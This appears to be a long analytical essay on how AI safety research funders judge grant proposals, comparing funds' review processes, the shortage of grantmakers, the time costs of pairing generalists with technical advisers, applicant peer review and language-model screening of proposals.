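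On paper this is very close to what Green-Lowe proposed, but it is less clear who judged the grant proposals. The launch announcement lists kinds of adviser but no names, and the fund's later calls refer only to "grant evaluators". One call has a leftover page header, dated May 2024, with the words "Draft AISF Terms of Reference" and the truncated "Technical Revie". Meridian had therefore probably drafted rules for a separate technical review by then, but the header doesn't name the reviewers or say who picked them.

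The fund's founders had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first round instead gave $4 million to twelve "solicited grantees", according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. When a fund invites its applicants, much of the technical judgement lies in choosing whom to invite. An administrator without technical knowledge has to get the list from someone else, and the advisers best placed to write it are likely to know the people on it.

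Open calls followed in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year and listed eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. None directly addresses whether the experiment would answer its question. "Feasibility" covers timelines, milestones and foreseeable problems. "Technical qualifications" refers to degrees, publications and past projects, and "peer review" means the applicants' own plan for getting feedback after they are funded.

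A generalist could fill in most of that form. The three researchers with the lie detector could score well with a clear timetable, good publications and a promise to consult other scientists, even if all their test prompts told the model to lie. An evaluator who knew the subject might catch the flaw and mark the proposal down for impact, but the form wouldn't lead anyone to look for it.

Applicants to the biosecurity call had to submit by 20 January 2025. On 12 May, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down, citing a financial crisis and the funding environment for US non-profits. (The Forum dates the announcement to June.) The Forum then took over the fund and made the second round of awards in November, giving more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that they were selected from over 100 proposals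 through "a rigorous review process", but doesn't describe the process.

Successful applicants had therefore waited about ten months to start projects that could last no more than twelve. Some of that wait was presumably ordinary review, but a funder that hires an outside administrator also takes on the risk that the administrator will fail. Good technical advisers can't do much to reduce that risk, but someone with general grantmaking skill might have asked about Meridian's reserves before giving it the contract.

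The takeover also put the fund under the Forum's board, which consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund pays for tests of the kind of models those companies sell. Under Meridian, it told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them wouldn't count against a proposal. The Forum can call on far more technical knowledge than Meridian could, but it has more at stake in the results. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, so it will also decide which bottlenecks to address.

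None of this shows that the fund chose badly. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes two finished projects from the fund's early grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone fix problems in a virology experiment, with original photographs and micrographs in many of the questions. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. Both groups received funding again in the second round, which suggests the fund was satisfied, though a funder describing its own grants will naturally pick good examples.

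### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It divides the work more carefully than the AI Safety Fund did. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out these steps:

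1. Administrative checks. The project team confirms that the applicant is eligible and checks its legal registration and finances.
2. First technical review. Research Sponsors, who are experts at the institute, read a short outline and judge its relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team. An outline must pass on all five.
3. Coaching. Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the methods, risks and budget.
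4. Second technical review. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full proposal.
5. Decision. A selection board chooses the grants. Each funder in the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria.
6. Monitoring. The sponsor follows the project, and the institute pays monthly in arrears against milestones.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most rejections came at the first stage, when the institute's own researchers read the outlines. About one in eight applicants passed that stage, and nearly three in five of those were funded. The timetable allowed a week between the deadline and the first results, and 800 outlines of up to about 1,200 words could total nearly a million words. Some applicants probably applied early, but a funder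 could hardly review that many outlines in time by emailing a few advisers who have other jobs.

Coaching is the most useful part to copy. In the paired model, an adviser who notices that all the lie detector's prompts instruct the model to lie gives the proposal a low mark, and the generalist rejects it. A sponsor can instead tell the team in the first week to collect lies the model told without being instructed to, and the panel may have a sound proposal to consider a month later. Coaching takes much more of an expert's time than scoring. If sponsors spent ten hours on each shortlisted proposal, the 101 proposals would have needed about 1,000 hours.

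A sponsor who coaches a project may become attached to it, so the institute keeps sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias". Afterwards, however, the sponsor helps judge the progress of work they helped design, and may be slow to admit that the design was wrong. But a newcomer would have to learn the project from scratch, so I suspect the institute's approach is about right for an 18-month grant.

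Part-time advisers have a different job here from the one Green-Lowe gave them. UK AISI lists seven, including the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. They "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, and the guidance gives them no role in choosing individual grants. Using eminent outsiders this way makes some sense, because a cryptographer working a few days a year can point out that the programme has neglected a whole line of mathematics but doesn't have time to read 800 outlines. The institute's researchers still have to turn such suggestions into a call for proposals.

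The advisers' ties to grantees and funders also show how small the field is. LawZero, which Bengio founded, is among the first 60 grantees. Bengio and Kolter had both received grants from Schmidt Sciences, which helps fund the Alignment Project, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first review onward, and it would be odd for an alignment programme to bar Bengio from both advising and applying.

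The administrative side relies heavily on host institutions. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with a university, non-profit or company, which receives the money and takes responsibility for any collaborators. This makes due diligence easier but shuts out some of the applicants whom an experienced generalist could help most. Payment in arrears has a similar effect. The $600,000 lie detector would cost about $33,000 a month, and a new three-person organisation might not have that much money before the first payment arrived. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

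After the first round, the institute said that applications for the next would open in the summer. It has since closed the programme and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The sponsors have presumably learned a good deal about which outlines turn into good proposals, and a funder would benefit more from that knowledge if it kept the same people for a second round.

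### Schmidt Sciences and the National Science Foundation

Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, funds several sciences and has a programme lead for AI safety. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names the lead as Michael Belinsky, a director in its AI institute, and announces 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models. The grantees included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of many claims made for AI, so the programme was not limited to people already in the safety movement.

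For a more recent call, Schmidt Sciences says its own staff and external reviewers assess proposals "holistically". The first consideration is whether a proposal engages with the scientific questions in the research agenda. The 2026 agenda would be hard for a generalist to apply. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* summarises the agenda's three aims, one of which calls for tests with "construct and predictive validity". A lie detector has construct validity if it measures lying rather than something that merely accompanies lying in the training data. It has predictive validity if its test results also predict what the model will do later, in real use.

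That call offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, and Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Careful review is easier to justify for larger grants, since $15,000 of expert time is 0.5% of a $3 million grant but 15% of a $100,000 grant.

Schmidt Sciences also manages the operations of a 2026 call that it issued jointly with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a small charity that funds research on how AI systems behave towards one another and towards people. The charity contributes its knowledge of the subject without having to build an office to handle hundreds of applications. For conventional foundations that want to fund safety research, a similar partnership may be more practical than hiring their own advisers, provided they can find a specialist organisation they trust.

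Open Philanthropy went further in that direction when it helped fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in 2023. The NSF is the main US government funder of computer science research in universities. Its program officers choose outside scientists to review each proposal, usually as a panel, but their advice isn't binding. The program officer makes a recommendation and a more senior official approves it. Many program officers are professors on temporary leave, so the person weighing the reviews is generally a scientist too.

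An outside donor gets an experienced administration, a huge pool of reviewers and the attention of university departments that might ignore a call from an unfamiliar foundation. In return, it gives up much of its control. An NSF panel should be good at judging whether the mathematics in a proposal is sound, but its reviewers may have spent their careers on preventing robots from injuring people, and may not share the donor's view of which AI dangers matter most. The donor can best influence the panel's priorities before the call goes out, when the partners agree on its wording, and it needs its own technical knowledge to do this well.

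The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another government funder, explicitly separates administration from technical judgement in its Safeguarded AI programme. A central team designs one selection process for all the agency's programmes, and the programme director, who is a specialist, makes the decisions. ARIA (2024) describes the outside reviewers as a source of "additional data points". They score only the parts of a proposal that the agency sends them, and they don't rank the applicants. This arrangement resembles ARPA-E's in the United States.

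### Part-time managers who know the field

The part-timers made the decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5, the scale Green-Lowe disliked because the scores came without reasons. Some of the same people set up the ARM Fund, which funds only AI safety work. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* explains how such a scale works in practice.

One manager takes charge of each application, assesses it in writing and scores it. The other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers check only approved applications, looking at matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law, and almost all of these applications pass.

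So the reasons are available at least to the manager in charge, although applicants may never see them. The process may also reverse the order a conventional foundation would use. Specialists choose first, and administrators can stop a grant at the end but seldom do. This avoids checking the finances of applicants who would be rejected anyway, but it gives a generalist little chance to argue for a well-run team whose proposal scored 2.4.

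The scores aren't independent, because the other managers can read the first manager's assessment before scoring. If the first manager overlooks the flaw in the lie detector, writes a favorable assessment and gives a score of 4, the next two may start from 4 and adjust. The fund could easily fix this by asking one colleague to score the application before reading the assessment.

Averaging also works against projects that divide the managers, whereas ARPA-E's directors can depart from the average. A project with scores of 5, 5 and −3 averages 2.3 and is rejected. A strongly negative score could mean that the manager thinks the project would do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress, in which case it ought to count heavily. If it only means that the manager finds the idea silly, the fund may be losing the kind of unusual project it says it wants. ARM Fund's managers say they are open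 to work with a high risk of failure, and they cite an early grant for Robert Miles's explanatory videos, made when other funders were sceptical, as one of their better ones.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, combines opinions differently. It recruits a few recommenders for each round, who read the applications, meet to discuss them, and state how valuable they think each extra dollar would be to each organisation. This value normally falls as the organisation receives more. An algorithm then calculates how each recommender would spend a share of the money, taking account of what the others have given. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets and make the final decisions. Granted AI, a grants directory, puts the gifts organised by the fund at about $152 million.

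This method favours projects that one person loves over projects that everybody mildly likes. If three recommenders each direct $1 million, and one of them thinks the lie detector is the best project on the list, that person can cover its $600,000 alone. A fund that averaged scores and required at least 2.5 would have rejected it with scores of 5, 1 and 1. But a single recommender who is a friend of the applicants, or who has missed the flaw, can also get it funded. This method needs recommenders with good judgement more than averaging does, because their mistakes don't cancel out.

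The fund also makes speculation grants, which allow faster decisions than the main process. If the recommenders in the main process later recommend the grant, the main process covers its cost. This creates a record of whose quick judgements the recommenders tend to confirm. The recommenders could also be wrong, so the record doesn't show who was right, but most funders have less information than this about their advisers.

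### Scott Alexander's question

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used this fund to challenge the idea that grantmaking is hard. Luke Muehlhauser had just written that millions of dollars would go unspent because Coefficient Giving had too few people to investigate grants. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell.

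Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander. They have spent some time around the community but may not have six years' experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to groups like those five, mostly because the groups seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works, grantmaking is easy and Coefficient Giving could do the same, but if grantmaking is really hard, the temporary grantmakers are probably doing harm and should stop. Alexander couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for staff and these organisations still lacked money.

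Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still have a gap in its budget. The group might want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Extra money might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving's minimum. The group might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving's staff couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or the group might be waiting in the queue.

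Muehlhauser didn't know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees, and Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many others generously. He knew something discouraging about some grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have chosen them. He also said that most of the new staff time on the governance team would go into strategy and creating new projects, whereas nearly all of the fund's grants, as far as he knew, went to groups that had applied.

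This last point explains much of the puzzle. Giving more to METR, a well-known organisation that measures what AI models can do, can be easy even when inventing a project and finding someone to run it is hard. Alexander's five groups would also have absorbed $50 million together, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that almost all of the groups had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the past year.

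Alexander's argument about the queue was stronger. If a group has a good record and is waiting only because nobody has time to look at it, a quick decision by a sensible part-timer could well be better than a careful one next year. Muehlhauser doesn't really dispute this in his reply. A better defence of waiting is the funder's minimum standard for grants. A $10 million grant can be better than nothing and still be a mistake if the same money would do twice as much good a year later. Whether it would depends on how many good projects the funder expects to find or create, and on how much good is lost by waiting a year when AI is moving this fast.

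The exchange supports the paired model only modestly. Alexander's temporary grantmakers are part-time, but they make the judgements themselves, and years in the community have taught them which groups other people respect. An officer new from a conventional foundation wouldn't know that, though they could learn the five names within a few weeks by asking around. Asking around would help them much less in judging a lie-detector proposal from three unknown researchers.

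A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to which applicants. This would take little effort and be useful, because a part-time recommender who sees a respected group short of money can't tell whether other funders know of a problem with the group or just haven't got round to considering it. Those two cases call for opposite decisions.

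### What became of the grants

Very little has been published on how AI safety grants turned out. The best-known attempt is Nuño Sempere's 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. Sempere used public information to compare the outcomes of 23 grants with what one might have hoped for at the time. Six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected and three less well than hoped. Three had failed, and for the other six there was too little information to tell.

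Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) had met or beaten expectations. Depending on how the six unknown grants went, the share for all 23 is between 48% and 74%. That seems a respectable record for a fund that deliberately takes risks. But one person set the expectations and judged the results, and many of the grants weren't for technical research. Sempere also didn't follow the rejected applicants, who might have done just as well with the money.

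The other programmes offer less evidence. The Forum's descriptions of its two finished projects list what the grantees produced, and the Alignment Project will compare each final report with the outcomes agreed at the start. These checks can show that a team delivered its lie detector, but not whether another way of choosing grants would have found a better team.

Even perfect records wouldn't be enough to show whether the choice of who judges proposals affects results, because the programmes are small. Suppose independent judges could label every grant a success or a failure, and about half succeeded. With 23 awards from the AI Safety Fund and 60 from the Alignment Project, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true success rates were about 34 percentage points apart. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%,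 each programme would need nearly 400 grants. The funds also attracted different applicants in different years, so a gap in their results might not be due to who judged the proposals.

The arrangements would be much easier to compare if they were tested on the same proposals. A funder could give 100 applications to a generalist with part-time advisers and, separately, to a specialist, without telling either what the other had decided. If they agreed on 85, the choice between them would affect only the other 15, and the funder could pay for a closer review of those or fund them all and track the results. The Alignment Project may already have part of the data. Its funders were free to score the same proposals by their own criteria, so the institute could publish, without naming applicants, how often their scores disagreed with the expert panel's and which of the disputed projects produced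 something useful.

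## Whether the paired model would relieve the shortage of grantmakers

The paired model can be useful even if it leads to worse choices than a specialist would make. If good projects go unfunded because nobody has time to look at them, a funder that makes 100 decent grants a year may do more good than one that makes 50 excellent ones. But pairing will only allow more grants if technical knowledge is what funders are short of, and if splitting the work means each grant needs much less of it.

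### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The staff numbers in Manifund's November bulletin add up to about 140, but they include support staff. Of the 75 people the bulletin counts at Coefficient Giving, 43 work on AI grant teams. If 30 to 60 people handle the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million.

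Part-timers already do some of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in its main 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, has fifteen evaluators. The two funds expect to distribute about $109 million in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown faster than its staff. By Hazell's count, its programme staff for catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. Its AI safety spending more than doubled in 2025 alone, and it expects that spending to roughly triple in 2026.

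In 2023 the shortage was probably worst in technical research. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023) that she had been the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants until a colleague joined that October. The governance and biosecurity teams had five people each. Cotra had still recommended about $25 million in grants that year.

Cotra thought a good team should know the most promising 5% to 30% of people and groups in its field, hear about most of the plausible newcomers, consider many of them properly, and check afterwards what its large grants had produced. Her own team fell far short of this. It hadn't had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might work on safety.

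A generalist could have helped with some of that immediately by running the form, arranging the meetings and collecting reports from grantees. But the team also had a long list of unanswered research questions, such as how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising. It needed answers to decide which research to back, and another administrator couldn't have supplied them.

### The 2026 hiring round

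In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised more than ten posts for grantmakers and senior generalists on five teams, which didn't include the technical AI safety team. It said that most of the posts didn't require deep technical expertise. According to the job description, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, applicants didn't need to be able to replicate a technical paper, but Coefficient Giving did want people who had spent time engaging with catastrophic risks.

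The funder extended the deadline by a week because it had too few applications. It ended up with more than 1,500, according to the rejection email posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Muehlhauser wrote in that post, while the round was still open, that Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than planned.

This is a problem for the paired model, because if a funder can't fill jobs that require little technical knowledge, dropping the requirement for technical knowledge won't produce many more recruits. Coefficient Giving seems to be short of people with good judgement who already know the field, and a grantmaker from a conventional foundation may have good judgement without knowing the field.

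Some commenters doubted there was a shortage. Robi Rahman asked why the funder didn't make an offer to the runner-up when a strong candidate turned it down. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but wouldn't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers' time was scarce too. Another commenter thought that saving managers' time was a poor reason to let millions of dollars sit in an account for a year, and Rahman suggested hiring more managers.

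Hazell had already explained that people with perhaps six years' experience who can manage others and set a strategy are harder to find than bright graduates. Hazell added that funders are slow to give new people authority because a busy manager can't quickly check a judgement about a grant, whereas a research manager can check a paper before it is published. Hazell also thought that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

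Hiring from conventional foundations could help with the shortage of managers. Someone who has supervised program officers for ten years has probably learned to spot weak reasoning and to decide when a junior colleague is ready to work alone. They would need to learn a lot about AI safety before checking a junior's argument for a particular grant. Still, Green-Lowe may have been right to recommend such people, even if relieving technical specialists isn't the best reason to hire them.

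### Whether the field needs more grantmakers

Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes AI safety grants, used a rough estimate to question whether there is a shortage. If 1,400 people work full time on AI safety and 50 make grants, there are 28 people for each grantmaker to fund. At about ten people per organisation, that is roughly three organisations each, and a grantmaker ought to be able to handle more than that. Many of the 1,400 don't need grants because they work for AI companies or governments.

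A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that Abramovitch was using the wrong ratio. In cb's view, the important number is how many people could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them, and grantmakers spend much of their time finding those people and helping them start. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and suggested that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

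Grant counts give Abramovitch some support. Manifund lists 232 AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. If all 43 people now on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams had been there that year, they would have averaged between five and six grants each. The true figure was higher, because the team was smaller and the public list is incomplete. Grantmakers also spend time on proposals they reject and on looking for founders they never find, and Hazell spent about a third of the job on things other than grants, such as strategy memos and hiring. Still, with so few grants per person, the time each investigation takes may not be the main limit on how many grants they make.

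Another commenter, David T, thought Abramovitch's ratio looked low compared with fields such as space technology, where funders have to read 75-page applications. He asked how much AI safety funders used part-time outside reviewers, which he called the standard way to remove such a bottleneck.

### How much specialist time the model could save

Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist investigating a grant spends 20 hours on technical questions and 40 on budgets, references, contracts and writing up the recommendation. If a generalist takes over those 40 hours of work, the specialist can handle three grants in the 60 hours that one used to take.

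But the two have to talk to each other. The specialist must explain what the experiment is for, answer questions and correct the write-up. If this takes ten hours per grant, the specialist spends 30 hours instead of 20, and the gain falls from triple to double. In general, if an investigation takes H hours, T of them technical, and briefing takes B hours of the specialist's time, output rises by a factor of

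H / (T + B).

When creating a project, the specialist can hand over less of the work, because they have to identify the gap, outline the research and judge whether a possible founder could do it. If 42 of the 60 hours are technical, the gain is only about 15%.

| Task | Technical hours | Briefing hours | Specialist's time per grant | Grants per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist does everything | 20 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
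| Reviewing a proposal, no briefing | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Reviewing a proposal, with briefing | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Creating a project, with briefing | 42 | 10 | 52 | 1.15 |

A specialist who reviews one proposal for every project they create would get about 46% more done. But if the briefing for a new project took 18 hours, handing over the other work would save the specialist no time.

Funders can also save time without dividing the job. A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less rigorously, and Hazell replied that AI safety funders were already doing so. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Cutting a 60-hour investigation to 40 hours would let the same staff do 50% more investigations, without having to brief anyone. Shorter investigations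 probably let through more bad grants, but a generalist who misunderstands an adviser might do the same. Even after these changes, Coefficient Giving said that staff time was its main constraint.

### What part-time advisers cost

At 30 hours per grant, 100 grants a year would need 3,000 hours of technical advice. An adviser who works ten hours a week for 46 weeks supplies 460 hours, so a funder would need about seven advisers. In practice it would need more, because seven people could not cover every kind of safety research without some of them being friends with applicants.

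The commenter who prompted Green-Lowe's proposal had warned that a part-timer takes as long to assess as a full-time employee and tends to leave sooner. Suppose a funder assesses five candidates for every one it takes on, at 40 hours each. Those 200 hours equal 4% of the roughly 5,100 hours that a full-time specialist works over three years, but 29% of the 690 hours that an adviser works over 18 months. Somebody who can tell good technical advice from bad also has to do much of the assessing, and a funder with plenty of such people wouldn't need the adviser.

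On the other hand, good people seem willing to do this work part time. Lightcone Commons has recruited well-known AI safety researchers and writers, and adds a 2% charge to grants to pay its evaluators. The charge on $45 million would be $900,000, or $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators if they shared it equally, though large funders pay less.

Advisers also have to take time away from research. Seven of them working ten hours a week would give up slightly less time than two full-time researchers work. Having specialists do all the work on the same 100 grants, at 60 hours each, would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time people. So the paired model takes fewer hours from researchers, provided the advisers don't end up doing the paperwork. Some researchers would accept losing the extra research time. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, agreed in a comment on Hazell's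 post that people with technical skills should give grantmaking more weight as a career.

### Training experienced grantmakers

A funder could also teach AI safety to people who already know how to make grants. 80,000 Hours has found few training programmes for grantmakers in this field. It names two, Ambitious Impact's philanthropy course and the Astra Fellowship, which includes some grantmaking projects. Mark Aiken, who reported decades of work in grantmaking and grant administration, offered in a comment on Muehlhauser's post to help design an introductory course.

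Training also takes specialists' time. A specialist who taught a new colleague for five hours a week over six months would spend 130 hours. With the figures above, the colleague would then save the specialist 30 hours on each proposal, which would make up for the training time after five proposals. On newly created projects, the colleague would save only eight hours each, so it would take 17 projects. If half the trainees turned out to be unsuited to the work, both numbers would double.

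Experience in biosecurity suggests that intelligent outsiders can learn enough about a technical field to make good grants, and some could presumably do the same in AI. The job description for the 2026 round says that many of the biosecurity team's most effective grantmakers "come from non-bio backgrounds". However, the description is meant to attract applicants, so it will naturally sound welcoming. Much of the team's work also consists of starting organisations and buying time for policy, which may need less laboratory knowledge than judging an experiment.

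Peter Slattery, another commenter, proposed a gradual route in which many people start with very small grants or part-time work, and funders give the best of them larger budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar by giving about 40 people $400,000 to $500,000 each for approving fast speculation grants. A funder could give a budget like that to an officer from a conventional foundation, ask for written reasons for each grant, and have a specialist read them after six months. The officer would learn by making real decisions, and the funder would see how the officer chooses grants in practice, which an interview can't show.

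### Having applicants review one another

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has tried asking applicants to review one another's proposals. With this method, the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

Suppose 100 teams apply and each reviews eight other proposals, so that every proposal gets eight reviews. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the average of three. A small funder could hardly get eight reviews per proposal from its own advisers.

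However, at two hours a review, the teams would spend 1,600 hours reviewing, and if twelve won grants, about 1,400 of those hours would come from the 88 that didn't. Three reviews of each proposal by paid advisers would take 600 hours. Applicants may also be weaker judges than hand-picked advisers. Only about one in eight applicants to the UK's Alignment Project passed its first technical review, and a funder might not want those who failed to decide who gets the money.

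Rivals also have a reason to mark each other down. A funder can remove most of this incentive by dividing the applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other's proposals, so that the marks applicants give can't improve their own chances. But friends in opposite groups could still help each other, which is a greater danger in a field where many applicants have trained or worked together. Some teams would also object to showing an unpublished idea to eight competitors, and a few proposals describe attacks on AI systems that shouldn't circulate widely.

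The bigger limitation is that applicant review only works once someone has applied. It would suit an open call for lie detectors, but it wouldn't help a funder decide whether the field needs them.

### Screening proposals with language models

A language model can read hundreds of proposals in an afternoon. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen applications for biomedical research. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes its system, which flags immature proposals before they reach outside reviewers. The system can only suggest a rejection, and a person has to confirm it, partly because European data law gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated processing.

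Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that three algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers put 46 of those (38%) back into consideration, and the foundation rejected the other 76.

The system may not have saved much work. The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 guidelines give each proposal three or four outside reviewers, and at that rate, dropping 76 proposals saves 228 to 304 reviews. If both checkers read all 122 flagged proposals, they did 244 readings, though each was probably quicker than a full review. The foundation probably also lost few proposals it would have funded. It funded 34 of the 638 that went forward, so even rejecting 76 at random would have removed only about four winners.

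An AI safety funder would find this harder to copy. The Spanish programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year, and its algorithms were trained on past winning proposals. Few AI safety funders have records on that scale, and a proposal that won in 2022 may be a poor guide to what deserves money now. A system that selects for similarity to past winners is also likely to reject the unusual projects that some of these funders most want to find. The foundation's own evaluators are sceptical, according to Science|Business.

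Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports a test on more than 200 past applications, in which AI did as well as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that later won funding. This suggests that AI could replace the generalist's first reading, but the paired model needs a substitute for the technical adviser.

### Language models as technical advisers

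*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested almost exactly that. A model wrote short proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one, and asked AI models to predict which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other researchers' scores matched the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

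With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question at the top of the page. A funder could avoid these mistakes by showing each pair in both orders and removing the question. Letting Fable 5 reason for longer raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

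The researchers' own scores suggest that quick advice can be unreliable. Baig and colleagues allowed them 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers from a different pair rose to 68% when the person felt strongly confident, but fell to 49% over all the comparisons. Fewer than one in five comparisons came with strong confidence. A funder should therefore ask advisers how sure they are, and expect them often to be unsure.

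Showing a model an adviser's past reviews may not reliably improve its assessments for a funder. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, only some did better. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which wouldn't help them judge an unfamiliar experiment.

Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models share researchers' overall preferences, not whether they can find a particular flaw. An AI model might be better at noticing that all the lie detector's test prompts contain an instruction to lie than at judging whether lie detection deserves $600,000. If so, AI would be most useful for reviewing proposals, where the paired model already saves the most time, and least useful for choosing research directions.

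A generalist would struggle to notice when a model had reviewed a proposal poorly. A human adviser who lost interest might send a short, vague reply, while a model can produce three confident pages that leave out the proposal's fatal flaw. The company that makes the model may also sell the systems that the proposed research would test.

Applicants use these models too. Bulla and Mikula's *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* found that only about 5% of recent proposals to a European fellowship scheme scored below its quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. The drop coincided with the spread of language models, but that doesn't prove they caused it. If weak applicants can now write polished proposals, a funder has to rely more on judging whether the experiment makes sense and less on how professional the proposal looks.

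A funder that wants to use a model as an adviser can first test the model on proposals with known flaws. A specialist could take 40 sound proposals and write a second version of each that contains a serious mistake. A generalist could then count how many mistakes the model catches and how often it objects to a sound version. At two hours per proposal, this would take the specialist two weeks. The funder would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, ideally with some new mistakes.
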